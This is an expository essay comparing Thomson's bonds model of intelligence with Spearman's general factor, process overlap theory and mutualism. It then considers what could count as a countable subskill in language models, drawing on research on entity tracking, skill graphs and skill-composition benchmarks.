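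Correlations between tests can reveal only the shared elements in which the test-takers differ. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a pattern puzzle that depends on telling red, green and yellow apart. Among people with normal colour vision, small differences in colour discrimination would not affect scores. A completely colour-blind person who had worked out the rest of the puzzle would have to guess among three answers. Two tests could therefore depend on the same process without it making their scores correlate, as long as everyone tested had enough of it. If people then lost that process, they would do badly on both tests.

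The same reasoning implies that transfer is limited. Klaus Oberauer, a psychologist who commented on the theory, asked why practice on tasks with heavy executive demands doesn't produce broad improvements elsewhere. In their reply, Kovacs and Conway list conditions for such improvements. The second task must use at least some of the executive processes that the person trained, and its demands on them must be high enough for the gain to matter. The person must also be at a level where more executive ability still raises the chance of success, so someone who already meets the second task's executive demands will gain nothing.

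This answer follows from the formula, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Failed transfer counts against shared processes only if researchers have first shown that all the conditions held. The paper concedes that particular training studies may still challenge its theory.

### The reply from Edinburgh

In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016) doubted that executive processes explain anything. Their title borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's image of a skyhook, an explanation with no support beneath it. Psychologists infer executive processes from much the same kinds of tests that yield *g*, and scores for working memory and reasoning are often nearly interchangeable, so naming the processes may only redescribe the correlations. Deary and colleagues would accept an explanation that started from known brain mechanisms, but they think neuroscience cannot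 yet supply one.

The objection is strong against any attempt to infer processes from a table of correlations, but weaker against the span tests, in which researchers changed the task and the pattern of scores changed with it. Even in those tests, researchers know what they added to the task but must infer how the brain responds.

Deary and colleagues also tested two of the theory's predictions on the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a long-running study of older people from the Edinburgh area. The first was that if the frontal lobes support executive processes, test scores should correlate more strongly among people whose frontal lobes have shrunk more with age. Using brain scans of 681 people with an average age of about 73, the researchers estimated shrinkage by comparing the volume of each person's frontal lobes with the space inside the skull. They then related shrinkage to scores on thirteen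 cognitive tests.

The general factor accounted for an estimated 52.7 per cent of the variance among people with the most shrinkage and 29.1 per cent among those with the least. The difference is large and in the direction that process overlap theory predicts, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant and is only weak support for the theory. Other theories could also accommodate this pattern. Deary and colleagues point out that people with smaller frontal lobes probably have lower scores on average, and that stronger correlations at lower levels of ability have long been observed.

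The second test examined Kovacs and Conway's claim that fluid intelligence can be traced to particular frontal and parietal regions, while *g* can't be localised, even though the two are almost identical statistically. Deary and colleagues built a score for each from separate sets of tests and compared both scores with the size of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. The scores correlated at 0.98 and had nearly the same relationship with every region.

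Kovacs and Conway replied that the tests were badly chosen. The supposed measure of *g* consisted mostly of tests of speed and verbal knowledge, and the measure of fluid intelligence included spatial and memory tests. This sample also offered little chance of separating the two scores, because scores that correlate at 0.98 will usually have similar correlations with anything else. The result does count against the claim that researchers can find brain regions for one and not the other.

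Deary and colleagues prefer to explain *g* by general features of the brain. They found a good fit to the data for a model in which brain size and a score based on many genetic variants both influenced a general factor, with some additional effects on narrower abilities. In such a model, *g* has many biological causes but still acts as a single variable on test performance. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of *g* general brain features explain. Kovacs and Conway allow for such causes alongside process overlap, and cite an estimate that the quality of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance in *g*. Deary and colleagues raise the figure to 20 per cent, at least in older people, by adding other brain measures.

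### Correlations without initial overlap

Test scores can also correlate because the underlying abilities helped one another grow, an explanation that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 and called mutualism. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading adds to vocabulary. In their model, the abilities are separate and uncorrelated across people at the start of life, and the correlations emerge as people develop.

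Their equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from each other's presence. For one ability *x*₁ that receives help from another ability *x*₂, the rate of growth is

d*x*₁/d*t* = *a*₁*x*₁(1 − *x*₁/*K*₁) + *a*₁*m* × *x*₁*x*₂/*K*₁

Without the second term, the first ability would grow at a pace set by *a*₁ and level off at *K*₁, its own limit. The second term adds growth in proportion to the other ability, and *m* is the strength of the help. The ability stops growing when *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m* × *x*₂, so its final level is its own limit plus a contribution from the other. If help of equal strength flows in both directions, solving the two equations together gives

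*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂) / (1 − *m*²)

and the same expression for *x*₂ with the limits exchanged. Both final levels contain both limits. If the limits are independent across people and equally variable, the correlation between the abilities is 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). With *m* = 0.25 it is 0.47, close to the average correlation between human ability tests, although neither ability is a component of the other and they share no elements.

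Mutualism nevertheless implies transfer. With *m* = 0.25, an intervention that raised the first ability's limit by one unit would eventually raise the second ability by 0.27 units. Kovacs and Conway consider such transfer between distant abilities implausible, since training studies seldom find it. They also object that elementary tasks should correlate in adults if the model is right, and cite evidence that these tasks do not. They think mutualism better explains why related processes form clusters, such as verbal ability, than why those clusters correlate. Bartholomew and colleagues had earlier found it unclear whether the model offered any advantage over Spearman's or Thomson's.

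Mutualism and overlap also differ in timing. In Thomson's model, a person must use the shared bonds while taking the test. In mutualism, as Kovacs and Conway describe it, the abilities interact during development but work separately during the test. Someone who lost the ability to read, for example, would no longer learn new words from books but could still define the words they had already learned.

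In 2019, Savi and colleagues moved the interactions to the level of individual facts and procedures, such as a multiplication result or the method for long division. In their model, each person connects these elements into their own network during development, attaching new elements to existing ones. If two elements are linked, directly or through a chain of other elements, the person has both or lacks both.

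Suppose, for example, that a person is equally likely to have or lack any given cluster, and that two facts belong to the same cluster in 30 per cent of people. Those people know either both facts or neither. In everyone else, knowing one fact is unrelated to knowing the other, so the overall correlation is 0.30. If one test asked only about the first fact and another only about the second, the tests would correlate without sharing any element, because links outside both tests can connect what they measure.

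If links are more common within a subject than between subjects, scores within a subject correlate more strongly. Factor analysis will then find group factors as well as a general one, much as it does with Thomson's sub-pools. Growth can also widen differences between people, because someone who already knows a lot has more to connect new facts to.

The table compares the models by their answers to the four questions.

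| Model | What the elements are | Independent across people? | How tests select them | How they produce a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson's bonds | Left open | Yes, in the basic model | At random | Sum |
| Thorndike's connections | Learned links between situations and responses | Unlikely, since people learn them in batches | By what the task requires | More connections, better performance |
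| Modern bonds model | Bonds, read as parts of the brain | Only if people differ little in capacity | By sampling, possibly in several passes | Scores give an estimate of total capacity |
| Process overlap theory | Executive and specialised processes | Several separate sources of variation | Executive processes more often than specialised ones | Sum within a domain, product across domains |
| Mutualism | Abilities that help one another grow | At first, but not after development | A test may measure a single ability | The level that the ability has reached |
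| Growing network | Facts and procedures | No, links make them go together | Tests may use entirely different elements | The elements that the person has acquired |

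## Does the bonds model differ from a general factor?

Thomson's critics disagree about what is wrong with his model. Some say it restates Spearman's theory, some that it can't be tested, and some that the evidence has refuted it. They can't all be right, because a theory that experiments have refuted must be testable and must differ from its rival.

### General ability in pieces

Tredoux argues that the two models differ only in wording. In Thomson's model any bond can add points on any test, so each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the pool is "a gaggle of little gs". Richness is the square of Spearman's loading under another name. Tredoux also cites J. C. M. Garnett, who argued on Spearman's side in 1920 that one can always rewrite a factor theory with more variables, much as one can give the same map different coordinates.

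In *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's modern supporters Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary describe the bonds model and the general factor model as statistically indistinguishable, but as offering "radically different interpretations of how the brain works". Thomson complained in 1949 that people took him to mean only that *g* is composite, when he meant that the causes behind the factors form "an inextricable tangle".

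The two models give identical correlations between tests, but they predict different effects when something changes one test. Thomson's example has four tests, which use 90, 72, 54 and 36 of 108 bonds. On Spearman's view, *g* is like energy and the specific factors are like engines, so if the engine for test 4 breaks, the other three tests are unaffected. In the bonds model, a person who loses all 36 bonds of test 4 should also lose about a third of the bonds behind each of the other tests, which is 30 of 90 for test 1, 24 of 72 for test 2 and 18 of 54 for test 3.

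The models also differ in how all four scores can rise together. Anything that raises *g* raises all four, but no single bond has such an effect, so under the bonds model, raising all four substantially requires strengthening bonds across much of the pool.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post replying to Shalizi, dismisses the choice between sampling and a unitary *g* as largely "a distinction without a difference". It compares *g* to height, which is the sum of many bone lengths but is still useful and ranks people on one scale. This is correct for prediction, because an insurer or employer doesn't need to know what *g* consists of. But the distinction matters for interventions. A surgeon who lengthens a patient's thigh bone makes the patient taller without lengthening the shin, and would be wrong to treat height as one thing.

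### Losing one ability and keeping another

Jensen (1998), in his defence of general intelligence, *The g Factor*, proposed a test that uses this difference. A researcher would choose two abilities that correlate highly in the population, then look for people who have lost one of them. If the correlation comes from shared elements, these people should have lost much of the other ability as well. Like Kovacs and Conway, Jensen points to brain injuries that impair one ability and spare others, and he adds cases of blindness, deafness and chromosomal anomalies. He compares the abilities to two electric motors that run off one battery. Both slow down as the battery runs low, so their speeds correlate perfectly, but a fault in one motor does not affect the other.

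The basic bonds model can't account for such cases. Two equally rich tests that correlate at 0.7 share 70 per cent of their bonds. An injury that leaves performance on the second test intact can remove at most the other 30 per cent of the first test's bonds, which would lower the score but not destroy the ability.

This calculation assumes that bonds add up. In process overlap theory they don't, and losing one indispensable process can ruin performance on a test even if no other test uses that process. A blind person who reasons well can't do a puzzle printed on paper but may still do well on a spoken test. Jensen's cases therefore count heavily against Thomson's simple sum but much less against process overlap theory.

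Correlations between tests are also poor evidence for a general ability. Jensen quotes the behavioural geneticists Willerman and Bailey, who suggest that tests may correlate because different parts of the brain developed under similar conditions and so have similar qualities, such as how efficiently nerves conduct signals. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes a similar possibility. Verbal, spatial and problem-solving ability could be located in separate parts of the brain, with different genes and no transfer between them, and still correlate because nutrition, illness and stress affect all three. The general factor would then measure a common cause, something like the quality of a person's upbringing, even though the three abilities shared neither parts nor a general ability.

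### Why people are not nearly equal

Spearman objected in 1927 that sampling theory rules out individual differences. Chance differences nearly average out over many independent draws, as the example with 10,000 bonds showed, and with a million bonds the standard deviation would be only 0.1 per cent of the average.

Such small differences would not change the correlations in Thomson's formula, because the variance of a bond cancels out. Their small size would not show in an IQ score either, because test-makers rescale scores to a fixed spread. But measurement error could hide them. Suppose people differ by 0.1 per cent in their true scores on each of two tests, and errors such as a lapse of attention add a random 1 per cent to each score. Almost all the observed variation is then error, and a true correlation of 0.7 would be measured as less than 0.01. Spearman's objection is therefore serious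 for any version of the model with very many independent bonds.

According to Tredoux, Thomson answered that people could differ in the average and spread of their own distributions of bonds, or in the bonds' quality. Tredoux calls this hand-waving. The reply does work, but large differences between people require a common cause of bonds, and that cause can easily outweigh overlap. Suppose the chance of having any given bond averages 0.5 and varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.05. Take two tests that use 1,000 bonds each and have none in common. Differences in people's chances contribute 50² = 2,500 to the variance of both scores, and luck in the individual bonds adds about 250 to each score separately. The correlation is

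2,500 / (2,500 + 250) = 0.91

without any overlap at all. A person's chance of having a bond now does much the same work as *g* in Spearman's equation.

Thomson could have avoided this by assuming fewer bonds. With a hundred bonds, the standard deviation would be 10 per cent of the average even if everyone had the same chances. But by the rule Mackie proved, tetrad differences in Thomson's four-test example would then scatter by about 0.04, which is enough to be detected in a large study. It would also be hard to keep identifying bonds with nerve cells, as Maxwell did.

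### What evidence could count against it

Jensen considered the sampling theory, as Thomson first stated it, too vague to test. He quoted the psychometrician Jane Loevinger, who wrote in 1951 that it "does not make any assertion to which evidence is relevant". He added that one could probably make the same objection to Spearman's mental energy.

Jensen nevertheless lists evidence against the theory, though to do so he has to guess which tests share elements. Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes, contain no words and almost no information. They have some of the highest loadings on *g* and correlate strongly with vocabulary, although the two seem to need different elements. People's speed at finding a digit in a printed set correlates perfectly with their speed at finding it in a memorised set, although only the second task relies on memory. The time people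 take to choose between responses correlates more with an untimed vocabulary test than with a test of clerical speed.

A defender of the theory can always reply that tests with high correlations must share more elements than they appear to. Jensen calls this reply circular, and it is, unless someone has independent evidence of what the tests share. The facts on his list therefore refute the theory only if we also accept a common-sense view of what the tests share.

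A training experiment that Jensen describes raises the same difficulty. Most adults can repeat about seven random digits or consonants after hearing them once. After months of daily practice with digits, some people could repeat 70 to 100 digits but still only about seven letters. Digit span and letter span correlate highly, so on Thomson's theory they should share most of their bonds, and strengthening those bonds should have helped with letters. Practice may have created new bonds that only digit span uses, which is plausible because people who can repeat 70 digits must be doing something they couldn't do before. But if a theorist can add new bonds after every failure of transfer, no training experiment can count against the theory.

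Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, agreed that correlations between tests can't decide between the theories, but thought that reaction-time experiments could. He reasoned that under the bonds model, a test's loading on *g* should increase with the number of bonds it uses. Pressing the right button when a light comes on is about the simplest possible test, so it should have a low loading and correlate weakly with IQ. Eysenck reported correlations above 0.60 between reaction time and scores on the Wechsler intelligence test.

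His other evidence comes from the United States military's aircrew selection tests. In 1987 Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, reanalysed the data by adding each of 17 tests in turn to six sets of eight others. A test of discrimination reaction time had loadings on the general factor of between 0.52 and 0.61. Its average loading of 0.58 was the second highest among the aircrew selection tests, above reading comprehension, general information and arithmetic reasoning. By Thomson's formula, a loading of 0.58 means that the reaction test uses a third of the pool. Eysenck thought one could hardly argue that such a test uses more bonds than a test of general knowledge, and called the results "fairly decisive".

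They rule out the simplest version, in which every test takes an even sample of equally important bonds. A test with few bonds can still correlate strongly with others if many tests use those same bonds. The dice formula gives a test of ten bonds a correlation of 10 / √(10 × 30) = 0.58 with any test of thirty bonds that includes all ten. Kovacs and Conway explain high loadings on apparently narrow tests this way, with executive processes as the widely shared elements. But the more tests include the same ten bonds, the more those bonds resemble a general factor.

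Some of Eysenck's evidence is more favorable to Thomson. Across eight reaction-time tests, the longer a test took on average, the more strongly people's times on it correlated with IQ, and this relationship was almost perfect (0.95). We would expect this if harder tasks use more bonds, although the pattern didn't hold for tasks that differed only in the number of alternatives. Jensen also accepts that complex tests generally have higher loadings on the general factor, as the sampling theory predicts.

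Eysenck preferred Spearman's idea of mental energy, and cited correlations of about 0.6 between IQ and the rate at which the brain uses glucose. He admitted that the samples were small and included many people with dementia and other diseases. Spearman had never worked out what this energy was either, so at that point later researchers still had to make both theories definite.

### Tests with nothing in common

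If bonds are independent, two tests that share no bonds will be uncorrelated. Critics point out that nobody has produced two useful mental tests that are uncorrelated. They argue that if every test draws on the same part of the mind, one may as well treat that part as a single cause.

Shalizi's complaint about how psychologists select tests is also a reply. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, he guesses that they would never accept a test that did not correlate with the existing ones, however much intelligence in the ordinary sense it required.

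*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* counters with the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, whose designers regarded *g* as a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine broad abilities. The correlations among its 29 subtests were nevertheless all positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. In a Minnesota study of twins raised apart, participants took 42 tests from three separately developed batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. It is hard to see how test selection could have produced only positive correlations across batteries whose designers had different theories.

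Selection may still affect what counts as a mental test. The psychologist J. P. Guilford, who believed in about 150 separate abilities, reviewed 7,082 correlations and found that 24 per cent were not clearly above zero. Jensen reports that after corrections for unreliable tests and for the narrow range of ability among the test-takers, all the correlations were positive, averaging 0.45. He also objects that some of Guilford's tests measured "divergent thinking", which doesn't meet his definition of an ability. That definition may be reasonable, but adopting it is the sort of decision Shalizi had in mind.

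Random sampling rarely produces two tests with no bonds in common, even when the tests are narrow. Suppose two tests each use 50 bonds from a pool of 1,000. They will share two or three on average, which gives an expected correlation of 0.05, and only about 7 per cent of such pairs will share none. Few experiments could distinguish 0.05 from zero. The critics have a stronger argument against Thomson's further claim that a test can draw on almost any combination of bonds. If it could, people who spent years trying to measure separate abilities should sometimes have succeeded. Their failure suggests that some elements are very hard to keep out of a mental test, which fits process overlap theory better than Thomson's.

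In Thomson's theory, the expected correlation between two tests depends only on their richness, so it is the same whether the tests come from one battery or two. If all the tests sample the pool evenly, the general factors of different batteries should therefore agree perfectly, apart from chance. The blog post misreads the theory when it argues that different batteries should yield different general factors, and that the three Minnesota batteries, whose factors were statistically indistinguishable, are evidence against it.

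### A fit that is too good

Even sampling also implies that one factor should be enough to explain each battery, but Shalizi concedes that real batteries need more. The psychologist John Carroll found ten factors in the Woodcock-Johnson data. *g* accounted for 59 per cent of the variance they explained, and nine narrower factors accounted for the rest.

Spearman's original theory has the same problem. Thomson describes how Spearman's followers dealt with it by "purifying" their test batteries. If two tests correlated too strongly for the theory, they declared the tests unduly similar and dropped one. Thomson saw the danger that they would notice the similarity only after the correlation had spoiled the result. Eventually whole groups of tests did not fit the theory, and they reluctantly accepted group factors.

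Thomson's sub-pools also let the bonds model explain why similar tests correlate more strongly. Suppose a pool has 50 verbal and 50 spatial bonds, and two verbal and two spatial tests each use 40 of them. If all four tests sample the whole pool evenly, every pair should share 40 × 40 / 100 = 16 bonds. If each verbal test instead takes 30 verbal bonds and 10 spatial ones, and each spatial test the reverse, two verbal tests should share 30 × 30 / 50 = 18 verbal bonds and 10 × 10 / 50 = 2 spatial ones, or 20 in total. A verbal and a spatial test should share 6 of each, or 12 in total.

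| Pair of tests | Even sampling | With sub-pools |
|---|---|---|
| Two verbal or two spatial | 16 shared, correlation 0.40 | 20 shared, correlation 0.50 |
| One verbal, one spatial | 16 shared, correlation 0.40 | 12 shared, correlation 0.30 |

All the correlations are still positive, but one of the tetrad differences is now 0.50 × 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.16, so a single factor no longer fits. A general factor can account for the 0.30 that all pairs have in common, and verbal and spatial factors for the extra 0.20 within each type. The general factor then explains 60 per cent of the shared variance, almost the same as in the Woodcock-Johnson data. The example shows that independent, equally important bonds can produce a realistic mixture of general and narrower factors. The match with the data is not evidence that sub-pools exist, because other numbers would have given a different split.

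Shalizi suggested another repair, a self-reinforcing urn scheme, but didn't work it out. Each ability starts as one ball in an urn. Whenever a test draws an ability, the ball goes back with a copy, so later tests are more likely to draw that ability too. Some abilities end up in many tests and others in few. This difference in popularity would probably not be enough by itself. If all tests favour the popular abilities to the same degree, the expected overlap between two tests is still proportional to the product of two numbers, one for each test, so a single factor still fits. Verbal tests would need to reinforce one set of abilities and spatial tests another.

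Either repair makes the model more realistic but harder to refute. A theorist who can choose the sub-pools can reproduce many different correlation tables. Factor analysts gained a similar freedom when they added group factors, so a good fit to real test batteries is weak evidence for either theory.

### Scores instead of correlations

In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi suggests that expected scores might distinguish the models where correlations can't. A person's expected score is the average they would get over many repetitions of a test, with random errors cancelled out. Suppose a single factor determines the expected scores on two tests, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. Someone one standard deviation above average on the factor has expected scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and someone two above has 1.6 and 0.8. If we plot one test against the other, everyone's expected scores lie on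 a straight line. More generally, if there are fewer factors than tests, the expected scores can't spread out in every direction.

In Thomson's model, people's scores can lie off the line that a single general factor predicts, even without random error, as long as there are more bonds than tests. One person may have most of the bonds for the first test and few of those that only the second uses, while another has the reverse, and neither needs to be on the line. Shalizi offers this tentatively, and notes that random error would scatter real scores around the line under either model. Averaging over repeated tests would reduce that error, but this is difficult with people because they improve with practice.

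The comparison has a further problem if the rival is Spearman's own theory, in which a person can have a lasting talent for one subject. Such specific factors don't average out when the person repeats the test, as Shalizi explains in a footnote to *g, a Statistical Myth*. With a general factor and a lasting specific factor for each test, Spearman's theory has more factors than tests, so expected scores can fall anywhere under his theory too. The comparison can therefore count against a factor model only if everything specific to a test is random error.

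## What could count as a subskill in a language model

Thomson's formula requires units that can be counted. In his example the units are dice, and it is easy to see which totals include each one. A language model's abilities don't divide into such obvious units, and labels like "reasoning" or "reading" don't specify any that could be counted.

To serve as an element in Thomson's model, a subskill would have to meet four conditions. Researchers must be able to identify it without using the benchmark scores it is meant to explain. Several skills must use it, because a subskill used by only one skill can't make two scores correlate. The models being compared must differ in how much of it they have, or it can't contribute to the differences in their scores. Finally, changing the subskill must change the scores of the skills that use it, at least in models that have everything else those skills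 require.

### Variable tracking as a test case

Keeping track of something that changes is a promising candidate for a subskill. In an arithmetic word problem, Mary has five apples and gives two away. In a program, a variable holds 5 until a later line subtracts 2. In a logic puzzle, somebody moves a key from one box to another. Researchers call this entity tracking when it involves objects in a text. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) writes such a task as a series of variable assignments, which makes the resemblance to programming explicit.

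Researchers can measure tracking without any arithmetic or programming benchmark. In one common test, a model reads a description of the contents of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and must say what a box contains. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, report that earlier studies with this test found robust tracking only in models with billions of parameters and extensive training on code. They used short stories instead and asked where an object had ended up. In one family of models, accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion, and a model with 410 million matched human readers. Which models appear to have this supposed subskill therefore depends heavily on which of two reasonable tests is used.

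A model's score can also depend on how it has to answer. Drożdż and Heilbron compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests and answer questions. Tuning raised scores on written answers by up to 52 percentage points, but it did not improve tracking when the researchers checked whether the model gave the right location a higher probability than a wrong one. A low written score may therefore reflect difficulty with answering questions rather than with tracking.

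Small models clearly differ in tracking, but two models with about 70 billion parameters scored close to 100 per cent on the stories at every level of complexity. Models like these barely differ in simple tracking, so it can't make their scores correlate, just as normal colour vision can't in Kovacs and Conway's pattern puzzle.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports that the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, did better on the boxes task after further training on code, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained little. One would expect such gains if programming and tracking share a subskill. But training on 500 billion more tokens (words or parts of words) of code changes much else in a model besides its tracking.

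The remaining condition requires an intervention. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read each object's location from a model's internal activity just before it answered a box problem. For objects that the text mentioned, these classifiers were right less than 30 per cent of the time. Classifiers that only had to detect whether an object was in the box under discussion were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model apparently keeps no running record of all the boxes and collects the relevant information only when the question is asked.

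When an object is removed from a box, the model attaches a kind of tag to it that makes the model less likely to name that object as the contents of any box. This would cause a mistake if, for example, someone took an apple out of one box while another still held one. Tang and colleagues predicted failures from this mechanism, found them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag, so changing one part of tracking does change performance on the box test. To show that this part is a subskill in Thomson's sense, someone would have to make the same change and find that programming or arithmetic scores also change.

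### Names, factors and components

The simplest way to get a list of subskills is to name them. A teacher might list "metaphor" or "solving a linear equation", and a language model could produce a longer list in seconds. Named skills don't depend on benchmark scores, but a model may not solve problems in the units that people, or the model itself, would use to describe them. Named skills also tend to overlap. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026), which organises skills into a taxonomy to choose combinations for training, points out that one can't value a combination of skills that share structure by adding up a separate value for each.

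Researchers can also infer the units from behaviour. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a factor analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that found three factors, and another of 60 models on 44 tasks that found eight skills. These factors may summarise the scores well, but they come from the same scores that subskills should explain. They correspond to *g* and the group factors, not to bonds. The "quanta" hypothesis divides a model's abilities into discrete units that the model learns one after another, but Liu and colleagues object that the units researchers recover afterwards often match no interpretable skill.

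Researchers can also look for circuits, which are connected groups of internal components that produce a particular behaviour. An advantage of circuits is that researchers can switch them off and see which scores change.

### A random graph of skills and texts

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to explain why models improve at many things together as developers make them larger and train them on more text. They assume that understanding any piece of text requires some skills from a basic set, but they don't specify what those skills are. These basic skills serve as the subskills.

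Their skill graph has a point for every skill and a point for every piece of text, which can be a paragraph to a few pages long. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires that skill. One of their examples is a classic test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To see that "they" refers to the councilmen, a reader needs to understand pronouns, cause and effect, and what councils and demonstrations are like, so the sentence would have a line to each of these skills.

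The theory depends on three main assumptions:

- The lines are random. Each text requires the same number of skills, *k*, drawn independently from the pool, although some skills may be more common than others.
- Multiple-choice questions, such as who feared violence, can test understanding. A model's errors on them closely follow its excess loss, the part of its error in predicting the next word that a perfect knowledge of the language would remove.
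- Excess loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text cut it roughly in half.

Arora and Goyal define a model's competence at a skill as one minus its error rate on texts that require the skill. A wrong answer counts against every skill that the text requires, even if only one caused the error. The estimates are therefore cautious, but they can't show which skill is weak.

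Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of texts. If the failures were spread evenly, each skill would fail in 10 per cent of its texts, but they could instead pile up on texts that require particular skills. The proof limits how far this can go. If the model fails on a fraction θ of texts, then at least a fraction 1 − α of skills fail in no more than βθ of their texts, provided that

*H*(θ) + *k*θ × [*H*(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

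Here *H*(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*), with logarithms to base 2. The first term reflects how many sets of texts the model could fail on. The bracket is negative and reflects how unlikely it is for so many random lines to connect those texts to the same few skills. More skills per text make this less likely.

With θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the formula gives no guarantee if each text requires only two skills. If each requires eight, it guarantees that at least 80 per cent of skills fail in no more than 31 per cent of their texts. With sixteen, the limit falls to 24 per cent. Arora and Goyal conclude that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text, as long as the loss falls equally fast on both.

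They extend the result to combinations by joining texts at random, two at a time. A double text fails if either half does, so its failure rate can be up to twice as high. A model with half the original loss is therefore no worse on double texts than the original model was on single ones. Each double text requires 2*k* random skills, which can be treated as *k* random pairs, so the same formula applies to pairs. Since a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, it should make a model as competent at most pairs of skills as it was at single skills. A hundredfold increase would do the same for groups of four, and a thousandfold increase for groups of eight.

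With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, and a large training set might have 10¹³ tokens. The model can't have seen most of these combinations, so competence at them would have to come from something other than memory. In the theory, this competence follows fairly directly from the assumption that loss falls, because a model that fails on very few texts must be succeeding on most of the combinations in them. The theory doesn't explain how the model succeeds, and its guarantee covers only the kind of text the model was trained on.

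Arora and Goyal do not cite Thomson, but their theory also starts from random samples of a large pool of elements. The main difference is that in Thomson's theory each test corresponds to a sample, often a large one, while in the skill graph each individual text corresponds to a tiny sample. A text that requires eight skills out of 10,000 has a richness of 0.0008, so by Thomson's formula, scores on two such texts would hardly correlate.

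Combining the two theories, which neither source does, shows how benchmarks could correlate anyway. Suppose that two benchmarks have 1,000 questions each, that every question draws eight of the 10,000 skills at random, and that the skills add up to a score as Thomson's bonds do. The average skill then occurs 0.8 times in each benchmark. Ignoring measurement error, the expected correlation is 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.44, even if the benchmarks have no questions in common. With 10,000 questions each, it would be 8 / 9 = 0.89. On these assumptions, the correlation depends on the benchmarks' length but not their subject. This is unrealistic because mathematics questions don't draw on all skills evenly. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as mathematics or news, which serve some of the same purpose as Thomson's sub-pools.

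The theory doesn't specify any skills, so nobody can use it to identify one, or to change one and observe the effect. Later versions add structure but don't solve this problem. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) arranges skills in levels. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a model extracts concepts from text and acquires a skill once it has learned enough of the associated concepts. Advanced skills have simpler ones as prerequisites. This seems realistic, but it makes the skills depend on one another, whereas Thomson's bonds are independent.

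### Skill-Mix and its successors

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, 2023) tested whether models can combine skills on request. The researchers chose 101 language skills with entries or listings in Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They drew *k* skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a text of at most *k* − 1 sentences that illustrated all the skills. GPT-4 and the largest version of Llama 2 graded the results, including their own.

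GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, earned full marks on 94 per cent of combinations of two skills, 52 per cent of combinations of four and 29 per cent of combinations of six, counting the best of three attempts. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did so for 28 per cent of combinations of two skills and 2 per cent of combinations of three. GPT-4 graded all these answers. When Llama 2 graded its own answers instead, its score with two skills rose from 28 to 90 per cent.

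Yu and colleagues estimated that over a third of GPT-4's correct answers that used five or six skills combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in training. To estimate how often a combination occurs in ordinary text, they multiplied the frequencies of its parts, which assumes that skills occur independently. They checked this assumption only for pairs. With six skills, the claim would hold even if the estimate were far off. With five, on the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 succeeded 12 per cent of the time, and the claim requires a success rate of about 10 per cent. The claim would therefore fail if the skills occurred together a fifth more often than chance.

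In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) then trained smaller models on texts that GPT-4 had written for this test, which combined literary and rhetorical skills. They tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common sense, which the models had seen in training only one at a time. The table shows how often Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters got full marks. Its last column is the cube of the rate for one skill, which is the rate expected for three skills if success on each were independent and combining them added no difficulty.

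| Training texts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 10% |
| One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% | 66% |
| Up to two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 86% |
| Up to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 88% |

Training on single skills almost doubled the success rate with one skill but hardly changed it with three. Training on combinations helped much more, even though the test used different skills. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. In Thomson's terms, this would be a subskill that every combined task uses, which is close to a general factor. Part of the gain may come from practice at fitting several things into very few sentences. The gain was small for larger combinations, reaching only 2 per cent with five skills.

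Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models combine skills less automatically than it had seemed. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that putting examples of simple tasks in a model's prompt could make the model worse at a task that combined those simple tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) treats switching between skills as a bottleneck separate from the skills themselves.

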